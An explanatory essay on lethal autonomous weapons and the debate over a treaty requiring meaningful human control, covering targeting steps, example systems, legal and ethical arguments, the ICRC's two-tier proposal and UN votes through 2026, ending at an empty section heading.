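# A treaty against removing humans too far from decisions to kill

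## How weapons come to choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Newspapers often call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Some philosophers, lawyers, campaigners and governments want a treaty to forbid weapons that attack without a person making a meaningful decision about whom to kill. Other governments, including several large military powers, say existing law is enough. Weapons that fit the definition entered service in the Second World War, and for decades they mostly attacked submarines, missiles and radars. The demand for a treaty came much later, as better software made it possible for these weapons to target vehicles and individual people.

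### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who opposes a treaty, gives the usual American list, the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*). This section uses five plainer steps, which are find, identify, decide, strike and assess. Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy howitzer hidden at the edge of a wood.

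To find the gun, a person or a piece of software has to search hours of video from a surveillance drone. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of 381 military systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a large American naval drone, the Triton, which operators can program to zoom in on particular kinds of object and send back the images. Some of this software is very simple. The sensor on a smaller drone, the ScanEagle, only distinguishes water from everything else, which is enough to find a boat at sea.

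The next step is identification. The shape in the trees might be a howitzer, a wreck, a decoy or a piece of farm machinery. An analyst compares it with what howitzers look like, while software checks the sensor data against stored patterns. In an autonomous weapon, the stored pattern is the target profile, which is the shape, heat signature or radio signal that triggers an attack.

Then a commander decides whether to attack the gun, when, and with what. Software can rank the gun against other targets, propose a munition and estimate the damage to nearby houses. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) treats such programs as decision-support systems, a separate class from autonomous weapons, because a person reads the output and then gives the order.

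Machines have long carried out part of a strike. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile picks out a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to the tank by infrared. The Javelin is not autonomous in the sense used here, because the soldier chose the tank. When an autonomous weapon is launched, nobody has chosen the particular object it will attack. "Last mile targeting", which *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses, falls between the two. In this method, software finishes an attack after a drone has lost its connection to the operator. This is close to a Javelin strike if the operator had already marked a particular howitzer, but it is an autonomous attack if the software has to look for a howitzer by itself.

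Afterwards someone assesses whether the shell hit the gun and whether it also hit the farmhouse, then decides whether to fire again. Software can help by comparing images from before and after the strike.

Software can be used at every step without making a weapon autonomous, as long as a person decides whether to strike after the target has been identified. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by when people decide. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made earlier and in general terms, such as "attack any radar of this type in this area", and uses its sensors to find the particular target. A decision-support system gives information to a person, who then decides whether to attack a particular target. Errors also have different consequences in the two systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a howitzer attacks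 the tractor, while the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the identification.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is often described in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which brought the subject to a wide public, used the loop to sort robotic weapons into three categories. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person is involved after activation.

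These terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, whose operator can be in the loop or on the loop depending on the mode. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage the target on the screen, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without the operator.

A human on the loop also has little control without time to react. Human Rights Watch cited the analyst Peter Singer, who said that operators of an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds have about half a second to overrule it, and that few do. The organisation therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its supervisor could do almost nothing. The US Department of Defense also used a broad category. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons defined an "autonomous weapon system" to include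 supervised weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013), and regulated these systems without forbidding them. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in American defence policy.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and it makes more sense to assess each of a weapon's functions separately. SIPRI's survey did this because a drone that picks its own targets raises far more worries than one that only navigates by itself. Target selection varies too. A gun that can fire only at fast objects flying towards one ship, for as long as the crew leaves it switched on, has much less choice of target than a drone that searches a town for two days for anything resembling a military truck.

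Weapons can choose their own targets without artificial intelligence. A landmine attacks whoever steps on it without anyone operating it at that moment, so some classifications count it as an autonomous weapon. US definitions are also based on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. AI matters because it lets such weapons work in more places and against a wider range of targets. Blanchard and Bruun note that governments worry mainly about machine learning that would let weapons work in open, changing surroundings and single out individual people.

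### A torpedo, a ship's gun and a searching drone

The Mark 24 "Fido" was an American anti-submarine torpedo with microphones. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) recounts that it first went into action against German U-boats in 1943. The crew of an aircraft judged that a submarine was below and dropped the torpedo, which steered towards the noise. Fido could not distinguish a German propeller from a British one, so identification depended on the crew's judgement about what was in that patch of sea. The torpedo had only a short time to find anything else.

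Ship defences went further, because a missile skimming the waves leaves too little time for a person to aim. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun, first went aboard a ship in 1980, and the US Navy describes it as searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, firing and checking for a kill by itself. According to SIPRI, the computer checks whether each object the radar picks up is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within a set range. It treats any object that passes all three checks as a target. The crew can adjust the speed limits, and a supervisor can abort.

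Automatic air defences are common and not especially controversial. SIPRI found them in at least 89 countries by 2017. They mostly shoot at objects, they stay close to what they protect, and at sea there are seldom many bystanders. Makers are more careful on land. The ground version of Phalanx fires only at incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also attack small, fast boats. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

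The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits or searches over an area before striking. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* lists it among the anti-radiation systems, which home in on radar emissions. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target but not the specific radar, and they may not know how soon the weapon will find one, or whether it will find one at all. A military radar emits a signal that few civilian objects resemble. A drone that has to recognise a truck, or a man with a rifle, from a camera image has a harder task and many more ways to fail.

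Most drones in the war in Ukraine still depend on people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer for the explosive charge and a commander who orders the attack. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the radio link to the drone, which gives both armies a strong reason to have the drone do more of the work itself. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in the war. CSIS judged that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could be given only a goal and do everything else, though Russia's V2U had come closest.

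### The duties of an attacker

The laws of war, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict, apply to every weapon, with or without a computer. Three of the duties they impose come up often in this dispute.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at a civilian bus behind it.

Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A sniper on the roof of a block of flats is a lawful target, but bringing down the block with forty residents inside to stop the sniper would break the rule.

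Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take beforehand to check the target and spare civilians. Deptula gives an example from his command over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. Iraqi forces had placed anti-aircraft weapons beside legally protected sites, so he had his pilots drop bombs with no explosive in them, which could wreck a launcher without damaging what stood next to it.

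Each duty calls for a judgement about a particular place at a particular time. Striking the roof puts fewer civilians at risk once the residents have left, and destroying the launcher is less useful once the battle has moved on. Whoever sends out a searching weapon has to make these judgements in advance for every object it might meet. The judgements become less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the more the area below may change. A commander can be fairly sure of them for a ten-minute flight over open sea, but much less sure for a day-long flight over a suburb.

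### The road to Geneva

The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that meet in Geneva. Governments add separate protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon or hazard. The existing five deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the clearance of unexploded munitions. A sixth could deal with autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, but a protocol that passes has at least the acquiescence of every military power taking part. The most recent review conference, in November 2026, gave the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported.

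The idea of a treaty came from outside government. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called in *Losing Humanity* for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which they said did not yet exist. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, began work in April 2013 with the same demand. That spring Article 36, a British member group, put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" for a proposed requirement that a person have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to count as deciding it. Governments moved quickly at first. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that Christof Heyns,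 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria in May 2013, and that 117 CCW states agreed that November to hold an expert meeting in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up the expert group that is still working.

There are now three positions. Some people want a treaty to ban any weapon that kills without a person having meaningfully decided on the killing, however accurate the weapon is. Supporters of the two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the use of the rest. The campaign now argues for a version of this that would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and limit other autonomous weapons. Opponents of any new treaty argue that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind whoever launches the weapon. Deptula adds that Russia and China would not honour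 a ban, so it would weaken only the states that did. Some critics of a ban, such as the international lawyer Nehal Bhuta, still want governments to agree on common rules. Bhuta told Fleming that some states would refuse a ban and that changing technology would soon make it ineffective.

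## The case for a treaty that keeps the decision to kill with people

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame, has proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. The phrase "removing humans too far from any decision to kill" comes from her chapter in *The American Way of Bombing*, a 2014 book on the law and ethics of air war edited by Matthew Evangelista and Henry Shue.

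Other advocates make the same demand for different reasons. Some hold that a machine must never start an attack on a person, however well it performs. Others worry about what a dictator or a small armed group could do with weapons that need no soldiers. Better software might reduce mistakes, but it would not resolve either of these objections.

### A duty that nobody can hand to a machine

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, begins with the right to life and leaves the performance of machines for later. Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argues roughly as follows:

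1. Everyone has a right to life, and a state or a soldier may override it only under narrow conditions.
2. Someone has to judge whether those conditions hold in the particular case. Otherwise the killing is arbitrary.
3. Judging this means interpreting rules, weighing lives against military aims and answering for the result, which only a human being can do.
4. A commander may pass the authority to kill to another responsible person, and must then supervise that person. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can pass the authority to it.
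5. States and soldiers therefore have a duty not to let a machine start lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate.

Much depends on the third step, which Asaro supports by asking when a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has published guidelines with three tests for this. The civilian's act must be likely to harm a military force or protected people, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other.

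Suppose a drone's camera picks up a villager shooting at a soldier. If the soldier was breaking into the house to rob and murder the family, the villager acted in self-defence and is still a protected civilian. If the villager was covering the retreat of an insurgent band, the villager is a lawful target. The footage could look identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to know what happened earlier, who these people are and what they were trying to do.

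Asaro contrasts this with chess, which computers mastered because its rules are fixed and need no interpretation. He wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could weigh conflicting readings of a law, and that perhaps none ever would. That claim is harder to defend now that language models routinely draft legal arguments for both sides of a case. But Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He answers no to the moral question, however well the machine performs. If software could distinguish civilians from fighters better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier.

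He defends that answer by comparison with the courts. A defendant has a right to question both the rule and its application, and to have a human being listen. A program would deny the defendant this even if it always reached the correct verdict. The comparison is fairly strong for police work and for strikes on named suspects far from any battle. It is weaker for ordinary combat, because the laws of war let an army kill enemy soldiers without warning or a hearing.

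Asaro also argues that having a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. The person needs training, information and time to think, and must be answerable for the decision. Asaro's proposed treaty would centre on the principle that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives "in each and every use of force".

Much depends on what counts as one use of force. Military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that people are never really out of the loop, because they decide when and where to send an autonomous weapon and what limits to build into it. In their view, a commander who launches a drone to search for targets has made the decision to kill, only earlier than usual.

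### How long before the death a person may decide

O'Connell's reply to Schmitt and Thurnher is that it matters greatly whether a person makes the decision "earlier". *Banning Autonomous Killing* starts from the principle that killing is lawful only as an exception, and only when necessary. Police may kill to save a life in immediate danger. Armies may kill in an armed conflict, where necessity still limits how much force they use. Whether killing is necessary depends on the circumstances at the time, which change. Even someone with a clear legal right to kill has to make a moral judgement about using it, and others must be able to hold that person to account. Criminal courts examine what a killer intended, and a computer has no intentions. O'Connell concludes that a human being must make the final decision at the moment of lethal impact or very near it.

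O'Connell thinks most people would agree that programming a weapon months or years before an attack is not meaningful involvement in it. For example, if the target is a howitzer at the edge of a wood, an officer who orders the strike ten minutes before the shell lands can know whether the crew is still fighting and whether refugees have stopped on the road beside it. An engineer who loaded a target profile for howitzers the previous spring can't know these things.

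O'Connell left negotiators to set the number of minutes. She suggested that the interval might depend on the target, with more time for a single enemy fighter than for a squadron of attack drones. Her test also covers some weapons that are not autonomous. A person chooses the target of an intercontinental ballistic missile, but nobody can call the missile back during the many minutes it takes to arrive. O'Connell thought her rule might oblige governments to fit such missiles with a way to abort. But a drone that picks out its own truck ten seconds after launch would pass a test based on time alone. A long delay before a killing and a machine's choice of victim are separate problems, and a treaty would need to deal with both.

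In 2014 O'Connell said the legal case for a ban rested on inference and analogy, and called the ban a new norm. Nine years later, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she held that existing law already forbids these weapons. The UN Charter bars states from using force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and outside war, human rights law allows killing only to save life. O'Connell regards these rules as natural law, meaning moral principles that governments cannot bargain away or reinterpret. An autonomous weapon whose software learns may select targets its makers never foresaw, so it could start an unlawful conflict or kill indiscriminately. Her example is a weapon sent against members of the Islamic State that "learns" to attack Iranian protesters, because Iran's government also calls the protesters terrorists, spies on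 them and imprisons them.

This part of O'Connell's argument covers fewer weapons than she wants it to. It assumes software that keeps learning after launch and can override the limits its programmers set. The Harpy, which looks for stored radar signals, does neither, and developers of newer weapons can freeze a trained model before anyone uses it. A frozen model still makes mistakes, sometimes strange ones, but testers can estimate how often, and a fixed boundary on the map can keep it out of a city. O'Connell also argues against predictable weapons, because they have no conscience and their commander cannot supervise each attack as the laws of war require. How persuasive a government finds this depends on how it interprets the commander's duty. Lawyers who think international law comes from the consent of states will also want evidence that states agreed to the rule.

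She later came to agree with opponents of a treaty that existing law is sufficient, but she thinks it prohibits governments from using autonomous weapons at all, whereas they think it allows careful use. She no longer considers an express ban strictly necessary, but she still wants one because she thinks it would teach engineers and buyers what the law requires.

### A new rule for a new threat

Mark Gubrud, a physicist and member of ICRAC, advised campaigners not to rest their case on existing law. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that ICRAC published but did not endorse, he called for a "Principle of Human Control". Under it, machines would not decide to kill, and at least one person would be responsible and legally accountable for each decision to kill. ICRAC had used similar words in a 2010 statement from Berlin. Gubrud did not claim to derive the principle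 from any body of law or philosophy. He reasoned that the laws of war had no such rule because nobody had faced the threat before.

He thought arguments from distinction and proportionality would fail. Soldiers misjudge figures in smoke and shadow, so the law cannot demand perfection from machines. Proportionality looks harder, but a commander deciding what is "excessive" has little to go on beyond examples and past rulings, which programmers could put in a database. An autonomous weapon may also kill fewer civilians than the alternative. If an army attacks a building that may have civilians in it, a 500-pound bomb on the roof kills everyone inside, while a robot that recognises people carrying guns might spare some of them. Anyone whose only concern is civilian deaths should also welcome a missile that turns away when it detects people near its target, yet that missile is in effect deciding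 whether to kill.

Gubrud found a warning in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over an area. The negotiators exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can deactivate and destroy itself. Their reason was that these weapons endanger fewer civilians. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same rationale, every improvement in target recognition would be a reason for another exemption. Gubrud concluded that worries about accuracy support regulation and slow deployment, but a ban needs an objection to machines making the decision to kill at all.

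Gubrud believed almost everyone, including many soldiers, already feels that objection. He explained it by arguing that wars end when people who have felt the burden of killing and the loss of friends decide they have had enough. He feared that a state whose machines killed according to stored doctrine would lose its sense of when the killing and losses had become too great. The evidence for this political prediction is thin. Leaders would still decide whether to go on fighting if their weapons were autonomous, and some have kept up very long bombing campaigns with human crews.

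If a principle is only declared, a government unmoved by it has no legal reason to comply. Gubrud relied on public revulsion to persuade governments. Religious leaders have taken up the same theme. The Vatican supports a ban, and Pope Leo XIV, in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, condemned the growing tendency to delegate decisions about life and death to machines as a betrayal of humanist principles.

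### The freedom not to fire

The laws of war permit much killing that they do not require. An enemy soldier who is asleep, eating or washing is usually a lawful target, but a soldier who sees him may choose not to shoot. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), by the international lawyer Yuval Shany and a co-author, bases its case against autonomous weapons on this freedom. The argument is meant to apply even if the weapons obey the rules of combat better than people do.

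The argument is that people who may lawfully kill sometimes choose not to, and that this freedom is valuable. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile and its orders. If such weapons replaced soldiers, every killing that the law allowed and a commander wanted would go ahead, and the weapons' perfect obedience to the law would make this more certain. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, where Shany has been a fellow, says war would lose a "residue of uncertainty" about what people will do, which keeps it from becoming fully scripted.

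The essay draws on the "naked soldiers" in the philosopher Michael Walzer's 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer collected soldiers' accounts of having an enemy in their sights and not wanting to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the enemy trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Robert Graves, in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath, disliked the idea of killing a naked man, and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German.

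One man's reluctance did not save the bather in Graves's story, but the bather's survival is not essential to Shany's argument, which is that the choice has value in itself, whatever its reasons or outcome. This also answers the suggestion that programmers could tell a weapon to spare bathers. Such an instruction would save some of them, but the weapon would be following another rule rather than making a choice.

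A soldier who can spare a lawful target can also shoot a prisoner, and a weapon that kept strictly to the law would have been better for the victims of war crimes. This is a serious objection to leaving everything to soldiers, but a less serious one to requiring a human decision, because an army could use software to block unlawful attacks and still have a person decide whether to carry out the lawful ones. In much of modern war, though, nobody has the chance to hesitate as Orwell did. A gun crew firing at map coordinates twenty kilometres away, for example, never sees the people it is firing at. The argument is strongest for weapons that target individual people at close range, where a person watching through the camera would see what Orwell saw.

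O'Connell and others also base an argument on the dignity of the person killed, a separate concern from the freedom of the person who shoots.

### Killing without soldiers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has campaigned for a ban mainly because autonomous weapons could let one person or a small group kill on a mass scale. Weapons that need a human operator can kill only as fast as operators can work. If nobody has to supervise each weapon, attackers can launch as many as they can buy or build. Russell therefore classes small, cheap anti-personnel drones as potential weapons of mass destruction.

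CSIS counted three to six people behind a typical drone strike in Ukraine, so ten thousand simultaneous strikes would take between 30,000 and 60,000 people. An attacker would have to recruit them, train them and trust all of them to go through with it. Autonomous drones would remove most of that requirement, though the attacker would still have to pay for the drones and get them to the target. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the drones could also kill a chosen group of people and leave the buildings standing.

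Russell's argument does not depend on a human decision having value in itself. In the scenario, a person does decide to kill, but makes a single decision for thousands of victims. The argument therefore supports a narrower treaty than Asaro's, aimed at weapons that are cheap, numerous and able to target people. It gives little reason to forbid a ship's missile defence. A treaty could not stop every extremist from fitting recognition software to a hobby drone, but it might prevent factories from making such weapons by the million for armies, from which they would spread to everyone else.

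Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch until 2022, worries about governments that turn their weapons on their own citizens. Police and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters, which machines would not do. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* that a dictator with robots need not fear that the troops would change sides. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where a crowd had gathered to resist a coup, and the coup collapsed. Such refusals do not always succeed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and his superiors replaced him and sent the troops anyway. But even a ruler who can replace a general has to find people willing to shoot.

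The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not riots and similar disturbances. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore leave a government free to use them against a crowd in its own capital. Asaro's principle also applies to policing, border control and guarding prisoners, so a treaty that followed it would have to cover more than the CCW does.

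### Why a treaty

A government could adopt any of these principles on its own. Advocates want a treaty partly because national policy is easy to reverse, and because a state that gives up a useful weapon alone may fear that its rivals will keep theirs. The American directive of 2012, which stops short of a ban, offers them little encouragement. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) recommends an agreement that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force and bans weapons that operate without it.

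Advocates also expect a treaty to influence states that never join. Asaro points to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Some armies still use both, but manufacturers find them harder to produce at a profit, and a government that uses them damages its reputation. O'Connell thinks negotiations could help even if they failed, by contributing to customary law, the body of rules that states come to accept as binding through practice. Asaro adds that a clear line protects against gradual change. Each small step towards autonomy can look reasonable compared with the last, but a series of them can lead to a weapon that nobody would have approved at the start.

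Timing was at first another reason for a treaty. States agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them, and O'Connell hoped to repeat this while no general yet depended on autonomous weapons. That opportunity has partly passed. Russell reported in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that more than a dozen countries were developing highly capable autonomous weapons and that some were already in use in current conflicts. A treaty would now have to take weapons away from armies that own them. The landmine treaty did this, but mostly among states willing to give up their mines.

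In 2014, O'Connell assessed her proposed ban's chances using a test from the political scientist Ann Florini, who held that a new norm spreads when somebody prominent promotes it, when it fits with existing norms and when conditions favour it. O'Connell thought the ban was gaining prominence and fitted the law well, but that conditions were poor because governments were buying drones and companies were eager to sell them. She took some hope from the landmine campaign, which had Princess Diana's support, pictures of injured civilians and a long tradition of moral thought about weapons.

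### What "too far" allows

Few advocates object to automation as such. Steve Goose, in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, written for Human Rights Watch in 2014, accepted that greater autonomy can have military and even humanitarian advantages, but called full autonomy "a step too far". A treaty against removing people too far from decisions to kill would let machines search for and identify targets, advise, steer weapons and call off attacks, provided that a person decides to attack. A treaty against all automation would forbid the Javelin from steering itself to a tank that a soldier had picked, and might forbid the software that helps an analyst tell a howitzer from a tractor.

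Most advocates would also allow defences that work faster than people can think. Asaro would let negotiators debate exemptions for missile defences and for reactive armour, which explodes outward to blunt an incoming shell. Gubrud considered the case for automatic point defence so strong that no credible treaty could fail to allow it. Under his conditions, the system must protect a place or vehicle with people in it from incoming weapons. It should stay switched off until there is warning of an attack, and a person should watch it throughout and be accountable for failing to stop a visible error. O'Connell would also allow defensive systems more automation, as long as they operate on the state's own territory or on the high seas.

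Gubrud, O'Connell and Asaro set different conditions. The ground version of Phalanx at an American base in Iraq protects soldiers from incoming weapons, so it could meet Gubrud's test, but it fails O'Connell's because it stands on foreign soil. Asaro's principle concerns decisions to take human lives. Firing at a mortar round is not such a decision, but firing at a helicopter that the radar has mistaken for a rocket would be. The ship version is a harder case under all three conditions because it can also attack small boats with people in them.

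## Prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest

Many of the governments and organisations that want a treaty now favour some version of the two-tier approach, which would prohibit a drone that hunts people but only restrict a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Diplomats in Geneva have organised their drafts around it.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the best-known version of this approach in 2021. It recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it recommended limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of their use, and requiring human supervision.

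A weapon is too unpredictable if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee. Users may not know who will be in the area when the weapon arrives, or how its software will classify what its sensors detect. In either case, the commander cannot estimate the harm to civilians, and so cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate. The ICRC regards prohibiting such weapons as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

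A ban on targeting people would add a new rule to the laws of war. The wording in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would cover any autonomous weapon set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and any whose target profile represents a person. The quoted words echo the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

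Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not run a significant risk of attacking them or civilians. An army that used one might also break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC also worries that police, armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons and use them outside war. Human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office gave a similar warning about armed groups and criminals before the November 2026 conference.

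The argument from battlefield mistakes would weaken if software could reliably recognise a surrendering soldier, which is why Gubrud advised campaigners not to rely on claims about accuracy. Better recognition would not weaken the argument about police and criminals, and might strengthen it, because a drone that can tell people apart is more useful to a secret police force.

Autonomous weapons that attack objects would remain legal within limits. The ICRC would let them attack only objects that the laws of war treat as military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location or how an army uses or intends to use them. Unlike a tank, such an object can return to civilian use after a weapon is launched. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.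 A weapon launched during the soldiers' trip might hit the bus after they have got off.

The remaining limits reduce how much a commander has to foresee. Suppose an army sends drones to find tanks on a plain. If the drones may search ten square kilometres for twenty minutes, an officer can check beforehand that no refugees are there and expect that to stay true. Nobody could do that for a thousand square kilometres over two days. A limit on scale, meaning the number of weapons or attacks, contains the damage from a software fault that all the drones share. Supervision gives somebody a chance to call the drones off if refugees appear. Negotiators would have to agree on the maximum duration, area and number. The 2023 report of the CCW's expert group mentioned similar limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

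### Why not ban them all

A single ban depends heavily on how it defines autonomous weapons. A definition that covers every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would include the automatic air defences that many countries already own, and few of those countries would sign. Negotiators could narrow the definition to exclude air defences, but then the treaty would not regulate them or anything else outside the definition. Under the two-tier approach, the definition can be broad because a weapon that meets it is not automatically illegal.

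Restrictions also suit weapons whose danger depends mostly on how people use them. A ban would stop a radar-hunting drone from making even a short flight over open sea, while a treaty that prohibited only the worst designs might let it circle over a city for a day. Limits on area and duration can allow the first flight and prohibit the second.

Human Rights Watch at first demanded a ban but has since accepted this structure. Speaking for the organisation in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a "valuable framework". The organisation still wants meaningful human control over every autonomous weapon that the treaty would leave legal.

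Supporters of a general ban can object that a drone with a target profile for tanks will often kill the crew, even though it does not target people in the ICRC's sense. On a strict reading of Asaro's principle, nobody has made an informed decision about those lives if the drone finds the tank by itself. O'Connell would ask how long before the strike somebody had last judged it necessary. The ICRC's own public language makes the objection harder to dismiss. Whether a particular tank's crew lives or dies is a life-and-death decision, and the ICRC said after the November conference, as the Jamaica Gleaner reported, that it had for years urged states never to hand such decisions to machines.

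Defenders of the two-tier approach can answer that the commander has made the decision to kill. An officer who has seen a tank column on a plain, and who sends a drone there for ten minutes, knows roughly who will die and why, even without knowing which tank the drone will pick. This is a good answer if the limits are tight. If a treaty required only "appropriate" limits on area and duration, a government could claim that a two-day search complied, and could cite the treaty in its defence.

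Armed forces have the opposite complaint, that the ICRC's rule is too strict. In many wars fighters travel in ordinary pick-up trucks, which are military targets only because of how they are used, so under the rule an autonomous weapon could never attack them. A government that expects to fight insurgents would give up a good deal by accepting it.

### The 2023 appeal and the General Assembly votes

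In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, with clear prohibitions and restrictions. Spoljaric recalled the appeal in a May 2025 speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, and warned that the time for effective rules was "rapidly shrinking".

That year, the CCW parties gave their expert group the more modest task of formulating, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could help draft a text that might become one.

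Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a series of resolutions by large majorities. On 2 December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to a meeting in New York the following May. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Officials from 96 countries attended the New York meeting. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN's record.

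In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Hürriyet Daily News. The vote was in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. In the two previous years, the full Assembly voted at the start of December.

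The majorities barely changed, but the resolutions called for more each time. The 2024 resolution led to a meeting. The 2025 text, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) quoted in draft, called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation". By 2026 the request was to negotiate. The United States and Israel voted against, though they had not done so in 2024.

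Governments risk little by voting for a resolution, because the UN General Assembly cannot oblige anyone to join a treaty. The 2025 resolution also accommodated sceptics by recognising in its preamble that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Declarations in Geneva are a stricter measure of support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. A year later, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are a fairly narrow majority of the CCW's 128 parties, well short of the consensus they need.

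### What the experts agreed in September 2026

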